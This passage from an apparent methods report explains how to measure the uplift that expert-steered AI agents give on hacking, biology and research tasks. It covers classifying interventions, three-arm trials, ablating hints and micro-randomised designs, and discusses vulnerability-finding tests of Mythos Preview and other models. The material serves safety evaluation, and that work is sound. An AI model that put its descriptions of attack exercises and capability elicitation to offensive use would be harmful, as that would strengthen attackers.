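| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days per paper | 3 | Logistical, or after the engineering was done |

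The intervention counts are not comparable. Zhong and colleagues count each restart of the agent's working loop separately. Safdar and Saadeldin count one change to the brief as a single intervention, although it demanded bolder hypotheses, added a check for novelty and listed five directions to explore.

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues classify 15 of their 22 inputs as setup and process management, 3 as research direction, 1 as clarifying a constraint and 3 as code they supplied. One bug fix appears in two of these categories, so they may have counted it twice. One of the process inputs gave the agent permission to edit files outside its own program. It contained no hint, so it is logistical, but without it the agent could not have adopted a method called RelP or rewritten a central prompt, both of which are on the list of breakthroughs.

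The message about radical approaches is harder to assess. Zhong and colleagues call it the most consequential intervention because it ended a plateau, and they stress that the agent conceived the specific idea itself. That supports their claim that nobody directed the agent to the breakthrough, but it does not show that the agent would have got there without the message. The researchers had also rewritten the testing software to run five times faster, and the agent used the new version from experiment 22 onwards, just after the message. The faster software may have contributed to the recovery, and the log does not contain enough information to separate its effect from that of the message.

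Other details weaken the claim of independence. The first of the nine "breakthroughs" is the starting version of the program, which the researchers built from two methods that did well in earlier tests. They also write that they gave no guidance about specific methods, but one of their nudges encouraged the agent to try a particular technique, the backward lens. The agent had already considered it and given it low priority, and the test showed the agent was right. The nudge therefore deserves no credit for the result, but we can tell this only because the log records where the idea came from and how it turned out.

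Safdar and Saadeldin asked an agent to improve the design of an image-recognition model over about 100 experiments. They describe all nine human interventions as strategic because the agent chose each experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results. But a person can leave all of that to the agent and still supply the ideas. The agent's last phase included adaptations of all five directions on the researchers' list, and Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the list shaped the work. By the end, the search centred on a low-rank attention design, and low-rank factorisation was one of the five directions. Under the classification above, supplying the list was at least a change of direction.

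They are also cautious about explaining an earlier recovery from a plateau, which came when the agent gained access to the research literature. At the same point, they began requiring it to ground its ideas in earlier work and allowed it to change the code. Any of these changes, or their combination, could have caused the recovery.

**MatHarness.** Fei and colleagues used their system to study how molecules on the surface of a copper-zinc alloy affect which metal is exposed there. They divide the human interventions into two parts:

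H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap covers one-time capability building, in which the team turned technical corrections into reusable instructions. H_run covers the oversight that every new run would need. By the team's categories, four of the 16 interventions were mainly H_cap. The other twelve were the original specification, two changes of goal, and nine approvals or choices between ways to proceed.

The split is sensible for estimating how much supervision the next project will need, but it is misleading for assigning credit in this one, because a correction that never has to be repeated still helped the first time. One of the four was a human-specified rule for discarding calculations in which the surface had rearranged itself too much. The rule may be good physics, but it was a human contribution to the result. It removed eight results and left 17, and the main finding, that most of the molecules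 tend to keep zinc away from the surface, rests on 14 of those 17.

Fei and colleagues also credit some of the same work to both the system and the humans. According to their main account, when a calculation kept restarting without progress, the system traced the fault and wrote a permanent rule against it. But they list the fix as a human correction in the table of interventions, and an appendix refers to "a one-time human diagnosis". They also describe the new focus on the geometry of the alloy's surface as a change the system made in response to evidence, but list it among the human changes of goal. Perhaps the system proposed the change and a person adopted it. An entry made at the time would have made this clear if it had stated whether the system had already raised the idea.

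Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions: a repair to the agent's software, a 24-hour extension of the deadline and a request to rewrite the papers more readably. They mention credentials and repository setup elsewhere, so the list is not quite complete. The agent had done the engineering before it received the extension or the rewrite request, so neither can explain that achievement. The claim that it did the engineering without substantive help during the runs is therefore well supported.

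Logistical help can have side effects. The repair reset the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and with each reset the agent lost some of the context it had built up. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the results, since the two papers had similar faults despite the different numbers of resets.

Both reviewers rejected the agent's papers. The remaining help, extra time and a rewrite, probably improved the papers, so the rejections are stronger evidence of the agent's limits than they would have been without it. Some members of the team disclose that they had publicly doubted that AI would soon automate its own research, so they had more reason to withhold this help than to exaggerate the agent's independence.

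These records, in which researchers classify their own interventions, are good evidence that help occurred, especially when admitting it weakens the researchers' case, as with the human diagnosis in *MatHarness*. They are weaker evidence that the help made no difference, because the researchers knew the outcome when they wrote their summaries, and a team that wants to demonstrate autonomy has a reason to prefer the milder label. Publishing the logs, as Kirgis and colleagues did for the run whose source paper had become public, lets outsiders classify the interventions again. But even perfect classification could not show whether the agent in *Pando* would have got past its plateau without help.

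### Help given before the start

An expert can also move a hint from the middle of a run into the first prompt. If the first prompt in the invented run had recommended the backup service, the expert would not have needed I2. The log would contain three interventions instead of four, and the agent would look more independent despite receiving the same help.

Kirgis and colleagues say the two papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths. One question asked for a method to detect when a certain type of prediction model becomes unreliable. Its background material listed four properties of these models and included a warning that a detector that ignores them "is leaving signal on the table". That hints at a direction, though perhaps not a useful one. The agent tried several signals from inside the model and found that they did not work, and the reviewer, who had worked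 on the same problem, agreed from his own experience. Help can misdirect an agent before a run as well as during it.

More general preparation is easier to defend. In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues added instructions about how long to explore before writing. These instructions would suit almost any research question, which is close to METR's test for a repair that does not distort the result. They also had little effect, since one agent still chose its method after five hours.

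In the architecture project, the starting material may matter more than much of the later intervention. Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent an initial hypothesis along with the question, and they attribute roughly 80% of the total accuracy gain on one standard image test to the first hypothesis it tried. How much credit the agent deserves for that gain depends on whether it came up with that hypothesis itself. Fei and colleagues gave their system procedures drawn from human experts. Their opening instructions also asked about different surface geometries, which later became prominent in the revised goal.

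The choice of task can also help the agent. A researcher who picks a question that is ready to be answered has already done part of the work, and an agent in a hacking exercise can usually assume that the target can be broken into. Evaluators should therefore save every version of the prompt, all the files and procedures they supplied, the pilot results that led to changes, and their reasons for choosing the task.

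Earlier findings can be the most valuable material an expert gives an agent. Suppose a laboratory gives an agent its unpublished results from several years of work. The agent proposes a new mechanism, and the agent's developer announces that the agent helped discover it. The laboratory objects that the discovery was largely its own.

The developer's claim is fair if the agent added something important to what the laboratory already knew. If the shared results already contained the main idea, the agent's part was closer to confirming or completing the laboratory's work. To tell which, a reader would need to see exactly what material the laboratory shared and when, along with a record of what the agent proposed before and after receiving it.

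## Comparing with experts who work without the agent

The most direct way to find out what the agent adds is to have similar experts attempt the same task without it. In the invented example, experts in this human-only arm succeeded in 25% of attempts, compared with 70% for experts working with the agent. Any other difference between the two groups of experts also affects the gap, so most of the effort goes into making the groups alike.

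### Setting up the human-only arm

Evaluators should recruit all the experts from one pool before anyone knows who will work with the agent. They can use a short skills test to pair experts of similar ability, then randomly assign one member of each pair to work with the agent and the other to work without it. If the experts choose their own group, as the 11 analysts without an agent did in Anthropic's experiment, the groups will probably differ in more than their use of the agent.

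Both groups then receive the same brief, tools, documentation and time limit. An agent can work for an hour while its expert does something else, so evaluators have to decide whether to match elapsed time or hours of expert labour. Elapsed time is better if the worry is how fast an attack could unfold, and expert labour is better if the worry is that a few skilled attackers could hit many targets.

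An expert who steers an agent in a test may already know something about the answer, because they built the exercise or watched the agent fail at it several times. If the expert who sent I2 already knew that the backup service was the way in, part of the pair's advantage over experts new to the exercise would come from that knowledge. The steering experts should therefore also be new to the exercise.

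Scorers should not know which arm each attempt came from. In a hacking exercise, software can check whether the attempt produced the contents of the protected file. Other work needs more elaborate precautions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had two couriers collect laboratory samples and mix those from both arms before other staff tested them.

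The participants themselves will always know whether they have an agent, and those without one may give up sooner. They may also use AI in secret, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials. One expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group can't easily get the drug. The interviewees suggested blocking AI sites and offering an amnesty afterwards, so participants can admit to cheating and evaluators can exclude their data. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on both the devices and the network. Only 4 of the 76 people in their control group later reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

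The agent can also change during a trial if its developer updates the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends fixing the model version in advance.

### Running the agent alone as well

The human-only arm shows how much the agent helps the expert, but not whether the agent needed the expert. For example, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers, making 25 attempts with an agent and 25 without. Attempts without the agent lasted an estimated 2.11 times as long. But in 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the participants reported that the agent did everything itself once they had started it.

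Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the agent, not the collaboration. Even the other six attempts don't prove the agent needed help, because it was instructed to stop and ask after two or three failed tries at an obstacle. Running the agent alone on the same papers, without that instruction, would have shown how often it could get past such obstacles.

An expert might even hold an agent back. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour hacking contest in which 41 of the 95 competitors agreed to use an instrumented AI assistant. They also ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on the same 17 new challenges, and the best of these would have come second. They conclude that people's poor prompting often limited results more than the models' reasoning did. If so, some teams would have done better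 by letting the agent work on its own. The contest is only weak evidence for this, because the assistant was not randomly assigned and the autonomous agents used different software. The second-place score also came from the best of 12 agents, chosen after the scores were known.

Evaluators have to decide how much routine help the agent-only arm may receive. If nobody restarted the tool server after a crash like the one at I1, the arm's results would partly reflect how often the server crashes. A technician who knows nothing about hacking can restart it. A script can reply "keep going" whenever the agent asks whether to continue. Because the script always gives the same reply, it doesn't give the agent the faint hint that the message at I4 might have given.

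With all three rates, evaluators can calculate the joint effect, which is 35 points in this example. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends the same three arms but divides the rates instead of subtracting them:

U = pair / expert alone

S = pair / the better of expert alone and agent alone

U is the uplift ratio and S is the synergy ratio. Both are 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8 here, since the experts do better alone than the agent does. Ratios are convenient for comparing different tasks, but they work better for novices than for experts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety evaluator. Experts who succeed alone in 25% of attempts can improve at most fourfold, to 100%, so no agent could reach that threshold with them. The difference in percentage points is a safer measure for expert-steered runs.

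### Using each expert twice

An expert who has broken into a network, or watched an agent do it, cannot attempt it again as a newcomer. The simplest design uses each expert once, which takes 40 experts for two arms of 20. A crossover design takes half as many. The evaluators build two networks of similar difficulty, A and B, and randomly divide the experts into four equal groups:

| Group | First session | Second session |
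|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network A with the agent | Network B alone |
| 2 | Network A alone | Network B with the agent |
| 3 | Network B with the agent | Network A alone |
| 4 | Network B alone | Network A with the agent |

Each network appears equally often in each session and each arm. If network B is harder, or the experts are tired by the second session, this affects both arms equally. Each expert also works in both arms, so comparing their results with and without the agent removes some of the variation in skill.

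The main weakness is that experts carry what they learned in the first session into the second. An expert who has watched the agent break in through a backup service may look for a similar service when working alone, and the agent will then seem less useful than it was. Evaluators can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, although that discards half the data.

Nadgir and colleagues used a crossed assignment with more tasks. Each participant attempted ten papers in random order, five with the agent and five without. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one in each condition. The participants had also chosen the papers, so the researchers made sure nobody attempted one they had seen during selection.

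### What the experts may use, and for how long

Evaluators must decide which tools to give experts who work without the agent. Paskov and colleagues found wide variation. Some trials allowed the control group only basic internet search, while others gave it access to human experts or alternative software. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends giving the control group the tools that people would ordinarily have, since comparison with a group that lacks a search engine would make any model look dangerous.

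Whether those tools should include an older AI model depends on the decision. Suppose that, in another arm, experts with an older, freely available agent succeed in 55% of attempts. The new agent then raises experts' success rate by 45 percentage points compared with using no AI, but by only 15 compared with using the older agent. A developer deciding whether a release would make matters worse needs the 15-point difference, while an evaluator who wants to know how much AI as a whole has strengthened skilled attackers needs the 45-point one.

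If evaluators give the control group a newer model every year, each release may seem to add little even as the total gain grows large. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study called this a "boiling frog" problem. The obvious remedy is to keep a control group without any AI, for as long as experts are willing to work that way.

Time limits create a similar difficulty, because an expert who runs out of time might have succeeded later. In the trial by Nadgir and colleagues, 5 of the 25 unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did, so the agent probably saved more time than estimated. In the invented exercise, suppose 4 of the 15 experts who failed alone would have succeeded with twice as long. The human-only rate would then be 45%, and if the pair's rate stayed at 70%, the agent's contribution would fall from 45 percentage points to 25.

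It is better to set a generous time limit, record when each attempt succeeds and plot the share of successes against time. If the experts working alone eventually catch up with the expert-agent pairs, the agent saves experts time. If their curve levels off far below the pairs', the agent lets experts do something most of them could not have done alone.

### How much 20 attempts can show

When two arms consist of different people, the uncertainty in the difference between their success rates p₁ and p₂ depends on the standard error

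SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts. For 70% and 25% with 20 attempts each, this is √(0.0105 + 0.0094) = 0.141, or 14.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the difference of 45 points has an interval of about 17 to 73.

The joint effect depends on three measured rates, and the agent-only arm adds 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045 to the variance. This raises the standard error to 15.6 points, so the interval for the 35-point joint effect runs from about 4 to 66 points. The evaluators can be fairly confident that the agent helped the experts, but the joint effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly all of the pair's success. Even if the true rates were exactly 10%, 25% and 70%, about four in ten trials of this size would produce an interval for the joint effect that included zero.

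Researchers disagree about how strict to be with such results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The 45-point difference would meet this threshold (p is about 0.001), but the joint effect would not (p is about 0.025). *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* focuses more on the risk of missing a dangerous effect, and recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters.

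The strict threshold makes sense for a claim that expert and agent achieve more together, but a result that misses it isn't evidence of safety. An evaluator who wants to claim that the agent adds little has to show that even the upper end of the interval is small.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many attempts. Estimating the joint effect to within plus or minus 10 percentage points would take about 190 attempts per arm. Even an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 45% would take roughly 90 experts with the agent and another 90 without it.

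Running the agent alone more often is cheap but adds little precision. Increasing that arm from 20 attempts to 200 narrows the interval for the joint effect only from ±31 points to ±28, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the arms that involve people.

Rare successes are even harder to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the group with AI as a starting point for detecting a success that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, there is a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and about 300 people would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

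When experts are scarce, evaluators need more information from each one. In the crossover design, if the results of an expert's two attempts correlate at 0.3, the interval around the 45 points narrows from ±28 points to ±23. Scoring the intermediate stages of the attack also helps, because it distinguishes attempts that fail at different points.

Many attempts by a few experts in the same arm provide less information than the same number of attempts by different experts. With the same correlation, 20 attempts by five people are only about as informative as 10 or 11 attempts, each by a different person.

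### A large trial with novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked without human guidance on a series of laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

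Four people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, for which a trial of this size would have been large enough.

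The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is consistent with none. The pooled analysis is also weaker evidence than the planned comparison because they added it afterwards to deal with the low completion rates.

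These results don't show what expert steering can achieve, because the novices were poorly equipped to correct the models, which often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, may get more out of the same models. Among the 20 professionals Ma and colleagues studied, experts more often broke the problem down and steered the agent, while novices more often delegated. Their study had no human-only arm on the main task, however, so it can't show how much the agent added to either group.

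The kind of work also matters. The models in the trial could only advise, so the participants did the pipetting themselves, whereas an agent in a hacking exercise issues its own commands. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another biology trial, done on computers instead of at the bench, in which AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate.

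The models were from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Experts also have less to learn from a model than novices do. So we can't tell from the result for novices whether the effect on experts would be larger or smaller.

### Trials with professionals

Some trials have randomly assigned working professionals to work with or without an agent. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent with 162 administrators who manage access to company systems. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate, and took 43% less time when accuracy was held constant. In Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, security analysts who sorted suspicious emails with another Microsoft agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than a control group's.

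Microsoft was testing its own products on defensive office work, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks. The first trial does show that evaluators can recruit more than 150 security professionals when the tasks are ordinary enough. In the second, Bono reports that analysts did not accept the agent's warnings automatically. Testing whether their judgement improved on the agent's would require an agent-only arm.

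Trials with specialists in more dangerous fields have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a three-arm trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts and its Claude 3 models. The trial found no significant uplift, but with about ten people per arm, it was likely to detect only a very large effect.

Some experts are now reluctant to work without AI, which makes this comparison harder to run. METR (2026) asked 57 experienced software developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

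METR had found in early 2025 that AI made such tasks take 19% longer. Among the developers who returned for the new experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the missing developers and tasks are those AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

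Evaluators of a hacking exercise can avoid part of this problem by setting the tasks themselves, which is one of the alternatives METR is considering. They should also have every expert agree, before random assignment, to work either with or without the agent, and count anyone who later drops out in their assigned group. If the only experts willing to work without the agent are those who get little from AI, the comparison will understate how much the agent helps other experts, even if the randomization is perfect.

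### What the arms leave open

The pair's success rate is 60 points higher than the agent's alone. That difference reflects everything the experts did in those 20 attempts, including the times they watched and decided to say nothing, so it does not show how much the advice at I2 contributed. To measure that, evaluators have to withhold individual interventions.

A failure in the human-only arm is also easy to misread. Suppose that none of 20 experts breaks in alone, but experts working with the agent succeed in 14 of 20 attempts. The uplift ratio is then infinite, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But with only 20 attempts, the experts' true success rate alone could still be as high as about 14%. Even if it is zero, the new capability belongs to the expert and agent together, because the agent may also be unable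 to break in alone.

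## Rerunning the task with interventions removed

To find out what I2 contributed, evaluators can rerun the exercise from the start many times with every intervention except I2. The drop in the success rate shows how much I2 mattered. No expert will repeat the same four interventions at the right moments across dozens of runs, so the evaluators first have to turn the log into a script.

### Turning the log into a script

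Every rerun goes differently. The agent may attack the services in another order, or the tool server may crash an hour later than before. A script that followed the clock would soon tell the agent to leave a web server it had already left. Each intervention therefore needs a trigger, a condition that describes the situation in which the expert acted. For the invented run, the triggers might be these:

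| Intervention | Trigger | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | The tool server has not responded for 60 seconds | Restarts it |
| I2 | Six attacks on the web server have failed without revealing anything new | Tells the agent to leave the web server and examine the backup service |
| I3 | The agent misreads the backup service's error message | Tells the agent that it has misread the message |
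| I4 | The agent asks whether to continue | Sends "keep going" |

Software can easily detect the triggers for I1 and I4. Detecting the other two takes some judgement, which a person or a second language model can provide as long as neither knows which intervention the evaluators are withholding. The script should also record when the trigger for a withheld intervention occurs, so that the evaluators know which runs the intervention could have affected.

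The evaluators should run the complete script first because, unlike an expert, a script can't be adjusted mid-run to address a new kind of mistake or rephrase advice that the agent has ignored. If the agent reaches 70% with experts in person but only 45% with the script, the 25-point difference comes from the experts' ability to respond to each run, and removing lines from the script will not explain it. In the invented example, the agent also reaches 70% with the script.

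The script does not make up for a withheld message with a later one, as an expert would. The ablation therefore measures what happens if nobody gives that advice at all, which is the right comparison for an attacker without such an adviser.

To learn what the agent does without I2, the evaluators have to run it without that message. Deleting I2 from the existing transcript would be less work, but the agent had already read I2 when it wrote the steps that follow. With the message deleted, the agent appears to abandon the web server for no reason and go straight to the service with the weakness. A reader might conclude that it would have found its own way there, when the deletion has only hidden the cause.

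### Results for the invented run

Suppose the evaluators test seven conditions, with 20 runs in each. These results are invented.

| Condition | Successes | Success rate | Change from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four interventions | 14 | 70% | – |
| Without I1 | 3 | 15% | −55 points |
| Without I2 | 6 | 30% | −40 points |
| Without I3 | 13 | 65% | −5 points |
| Without I4 | 14 | 70% | 0 points |
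| Only I1 | 5 | 25% | −45 points |
| None | 2 | 10% | −60 points |

The restart (I1) has the largest effect of the four interventions, at 55 points, but gives the agent no information about how to break in. The size of the effect depends mostly on how unreliable the tool server is. Runs without I1 succeed about a fifth as often as runs with all four interventions, as we would expect if the server crashed in about four runs out of five and every crash ended the run. If the server never crashed, I1 would have no effect, even though the agent would be no more capable than before.

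A real attacker would restart the program, so the evaluators should keep I1 in every condition and compare the expert's messages with the 25% that the agent achieves with the restart alone. Against that baseline, the three messages raise the success rate by 45 points, and nearly all of the gain seems to come from I2. If the agent-only arm had no restarts either, the same correction raises its rate from 10% to 25% and reduces the joint effect from 35 points to 20 (70 − 25 − 25). The choice of baseline therefore matters, although the difference between 2 successes and 5 is uncertain.

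The 5 points for I3 could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 20) = 0.148

so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 34. I3 may have done nothing, or it may have been nearly as useful as I2. The zero for I4 is just as uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the evaluators would need almost 1,400 runs in each condition. For I2, by contrast, the interval runs from 12 to 68 points, so 20 runs are enough to show that it helped, though not how much.

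The record of triggers can make the test more sensitive. If the agent misreads the error message in only half the runs, I3 can have no effect in the other half, and those runs only add noise. The evaluators can use the record to restrict the comparison to runs in which the misreading occurred. This is fair because the misreading happens before the script sends or withholds I3, so withholding it cannot have changed which runs qualify.

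### When removing one message at a time misleads

The four losses add up to 100 points, although the interventions together raised the success rate by only 60. This is the same double counting that occurs when evaluators remove the expert and the agent in turn, but it can produce much worse errors when they remove individual messages.

Suppose that, shortly after I2, the expert had also mentioned that the backup service was running outdated software. Either message would have been enough to send the agent there. If the evaluators withhold only one, the success rate stays at 70%, so each message seems worthless when tested alone. If they withhold both, the rate falls to 25%.

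The opposite error occurs with messages that work only together. Suppose one message tells the agent which file contains a password and another tells it which account the password opens. The agent succeeds in 70% of runs with both messages and in 25% with one or neither. Removing either message lowers the success rate by 45 percentage points, so each appears responsible for the whole gain.

One check that takes little extra work is to add each intervention by itself to a run with no help, as well as removing it from a run with all the help. Two messages that can replace each other appear worthless when removed one at a time but valuable when added one at a time, and the reverse is true of two messages that only work together. I1 is worth 15 points when added alone and 55 points when removed from the full set, which suggests that most of its value depends on the messages that follow.

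A useful hint can fail both tests. If the server crashes early and nobody restarts it, adding the advice about the backup service achieves almost nothing, because the agent can no longer issue commands. If the agent receives all the help, including a second message with the same advice, removing the first message changes nothing. The advice may still be worth 45 points. This is another reason to keep the restart in every condition.

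### Testing combinations

Only by testing every combination can evaluators be sure of finding such dependencies. With k interventions there are 2ᵏ combinations, since each intervention can be present or absent. Four interventions give 16 combinations, or 320 runs at 20 runs each. Ten give 1,024 combinations and 20,480 runs. (The Shapley value needs the success rate of every combination too.)

Testing all 16 combinations uses runs efficiently, because every run provides information about all four interventions. With ten runs per combination, or 160 in total, each intervention is present in 80 runs and absent in 80. Removing one intervention at a time would take 400 runs to compare groups of the same size, with 80 for the complete script and 80 for each of the four removals. But the two designs measure different things. Testing all 16 gives the average effect of a message across all combinations,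 including many in which it could not have helped. I3, for example, is useless in runs where the agent never reaches the backup service.

Grouping interventions is the simplest way to reduce the number of conditions. Evaluators can leave the restart and "keep going" in every run and test only the four combinations of I2 and I3. In a longer run, they can treat all the hints about one stage of the attack as a single intervention. If removing the whole group makes no difference, they usually don't need to test its members individually. If it makes a large difference, they can split the group and test again. Removing the group also shows the effect of hints that could replace each other, which removing only one of them could miss.

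In a partial factorial design, evaluators run only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. For four interventions, they can run just the eight combinations that contain an even number of them: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each intervention is present in half of these combinations, and each of the others appears in half of the combinations with it and half of those without it. However, evaluators can no longer tell some dependencies apart. If I1 and I2 reinforce each other, the results look the same as if I3 and I4 did. With ten interventions, 32 well-chosen combinations can replace the full 1,024 and still separate each intervention's average effect from the effects of pairs.

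### Withholding help at random during live runs

Scripts work badly when the expert helps by reacting quickly to whatever the agent does. In that case, the evaluators can keep the expert and use a software coin flip to determine whether each message reaches the agent.

Health researchers use this design, the micro-randomised trial, to test phone messages that encourage healthier behaviour, and one participant can supply hundreds of comparisons. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) uses the example of HeartSteps, which randomised whether a participant received a suggestion to be active five times a day for 42 days. Each person was thus randomised 210 times, and the outcome each time was the number of steps they took in the next 30 minutes. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) mentions a trial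 on giving up smoking that randomised every minute for ten days.

In an expert-steered run, the expert would write a message whenever they wanted to help, and the software would deliver it half the time. The outcome might be whether the agent reaches the next stage of the attack within 30 minutes. Suppose that experts write 80 messages over 20 runs. The software delivers 40, and the agent advances after 24 of them. It withholds the other 40, and the agent advances after 12. These figures are invented, and they give success rates of 60% and 30%. Trials with yes-or-no outcomes often report the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates:

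ln(0.60 / 0.30) = 0.69

A value of 0 would mean that the messages made no difference, and here they doubled the chance of advancing.

This design avoids the confounding in ordinary logs because the expert wanted to step in at all 80 moments, and a coin flip alone determined whether the agent received the message. Health trials likewise count only the moments when a message would be appropriate. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) defines the effect as the expected difference in outcome between delivering and withholding treatment, given availability and recent history.

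A trial can also have more than two options, as *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) does. In a hacking exercise, the software might deliver the expert's exact hint, a general message such as "try something else", or nothing. If the general message worked as well as the exact hint, the hint helped more by prompting the agent to change its approach than by giving it information.

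The result depends on how often the trial withholds help. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the measured effect is an average over the histories that the trial's randomisation produces. A hint may help an agent more if it has missed half the earlier hints than if it has received them all. The average also covers many different messages, so it reveals little about I2 in particular. An agent can also reach the next stage sooner without being any more likely to finish. Evaluators should exempt restarts from the coin flip, since withholding one would end the run. They also need a rule for when an expert resends a withheld message, and the simplest is to treat it as new and flip the coin again.

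### Hints in the dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 several companies tested how much help other models needed to find flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. Two of the flaws, one in the FreeBSD operating system and a subtler one in OpenBSD, became the focus of a public argument. The companies gave all their hints before the models started, but some gave more than others, so the tests can be roughly ordered by how much help the models got.

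Anthropic gave its model the least guidance. Carlini and colleagues supplied a whole project's source code and a prompt that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and each copy of the agent then focused on a different file. About a thousand runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A person who names the right file saves the model most of this search.

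In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the single function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained each flaw. He added context about what the function does and, for the OpenBSD flaw, a hint about the kind of behaviour to consider. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, but only one recovered the full analysis of the OpenBSD flaw, and a second recovered part of it. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

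After a reader objected, Fort tested whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed. Six models saw each version three times. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 attempts, but they also flagged the fixed code in 12 of 18, and three of the models flagged it every time. The original result of eight out of eight is therefore much less impressive. Many of the answers described the real error accurately, but someone who did not already know whether the code was safe could not have relied on them.

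Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes tests between these extremes. Semgrep asked five models to find the vulnerability in the complete file, eight times each, and then repeated the test with only the relevant function. Adding up its run-by-run results gives the following totals:

| Result | Complete file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD: right function as the main finding | 2 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
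| FreeBSD: full explanation | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| OpenBSD: right function as the main finding | 1 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| OpenBSD: all three parts of the explanation | 0 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Semgrep concludes that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That is fair for attempts with the complete file, but for attempts with the function alone it holds only under the strict standard. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all made the right FreeBSD function their main finding in eight of eight attempts, and Semgrep writes that all three identified the nature of the bug. But naming the right function is easy for a model that has been shown only one, and this easier scoring accounts for some of the jump from 2 to 35. Semgrep's records are also inconsistent. Its prose treats DeepSeek R1 as having failed every FreeBSD attempt with the function alone, while its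 run-by-run table lists four successes. One of the four complete OpenBSD explanations ends by declaring the code safe.

The eight failures with the complete file are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that fails all eight attempts could still have a success rate of about 30%. By comparison, Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, although it spread them over many files.

Both companies had something to gain from their conclusions. AISLE, where Fort is founder and chief scientist, sells an AI system that finds and fixes flaws using widely available models, so it benefits if the system around a model matters more than the model. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later claimed that the company matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws. Semgrep sells conventional code-scanning tools. Its experiment found that models did better when such a tool first narrowed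 the search, a result Semgrep called "not unwelcome". *Mythos & Semgrep* (2026) advises customers to combine AI with such tools, and also discloses early access to new models from several AI developers and a grant from OpenAI. These interests are a reason to look closely at the set-ups and to give more weight to results that hurt the company reporting them, such as Fort's test on fixed code.

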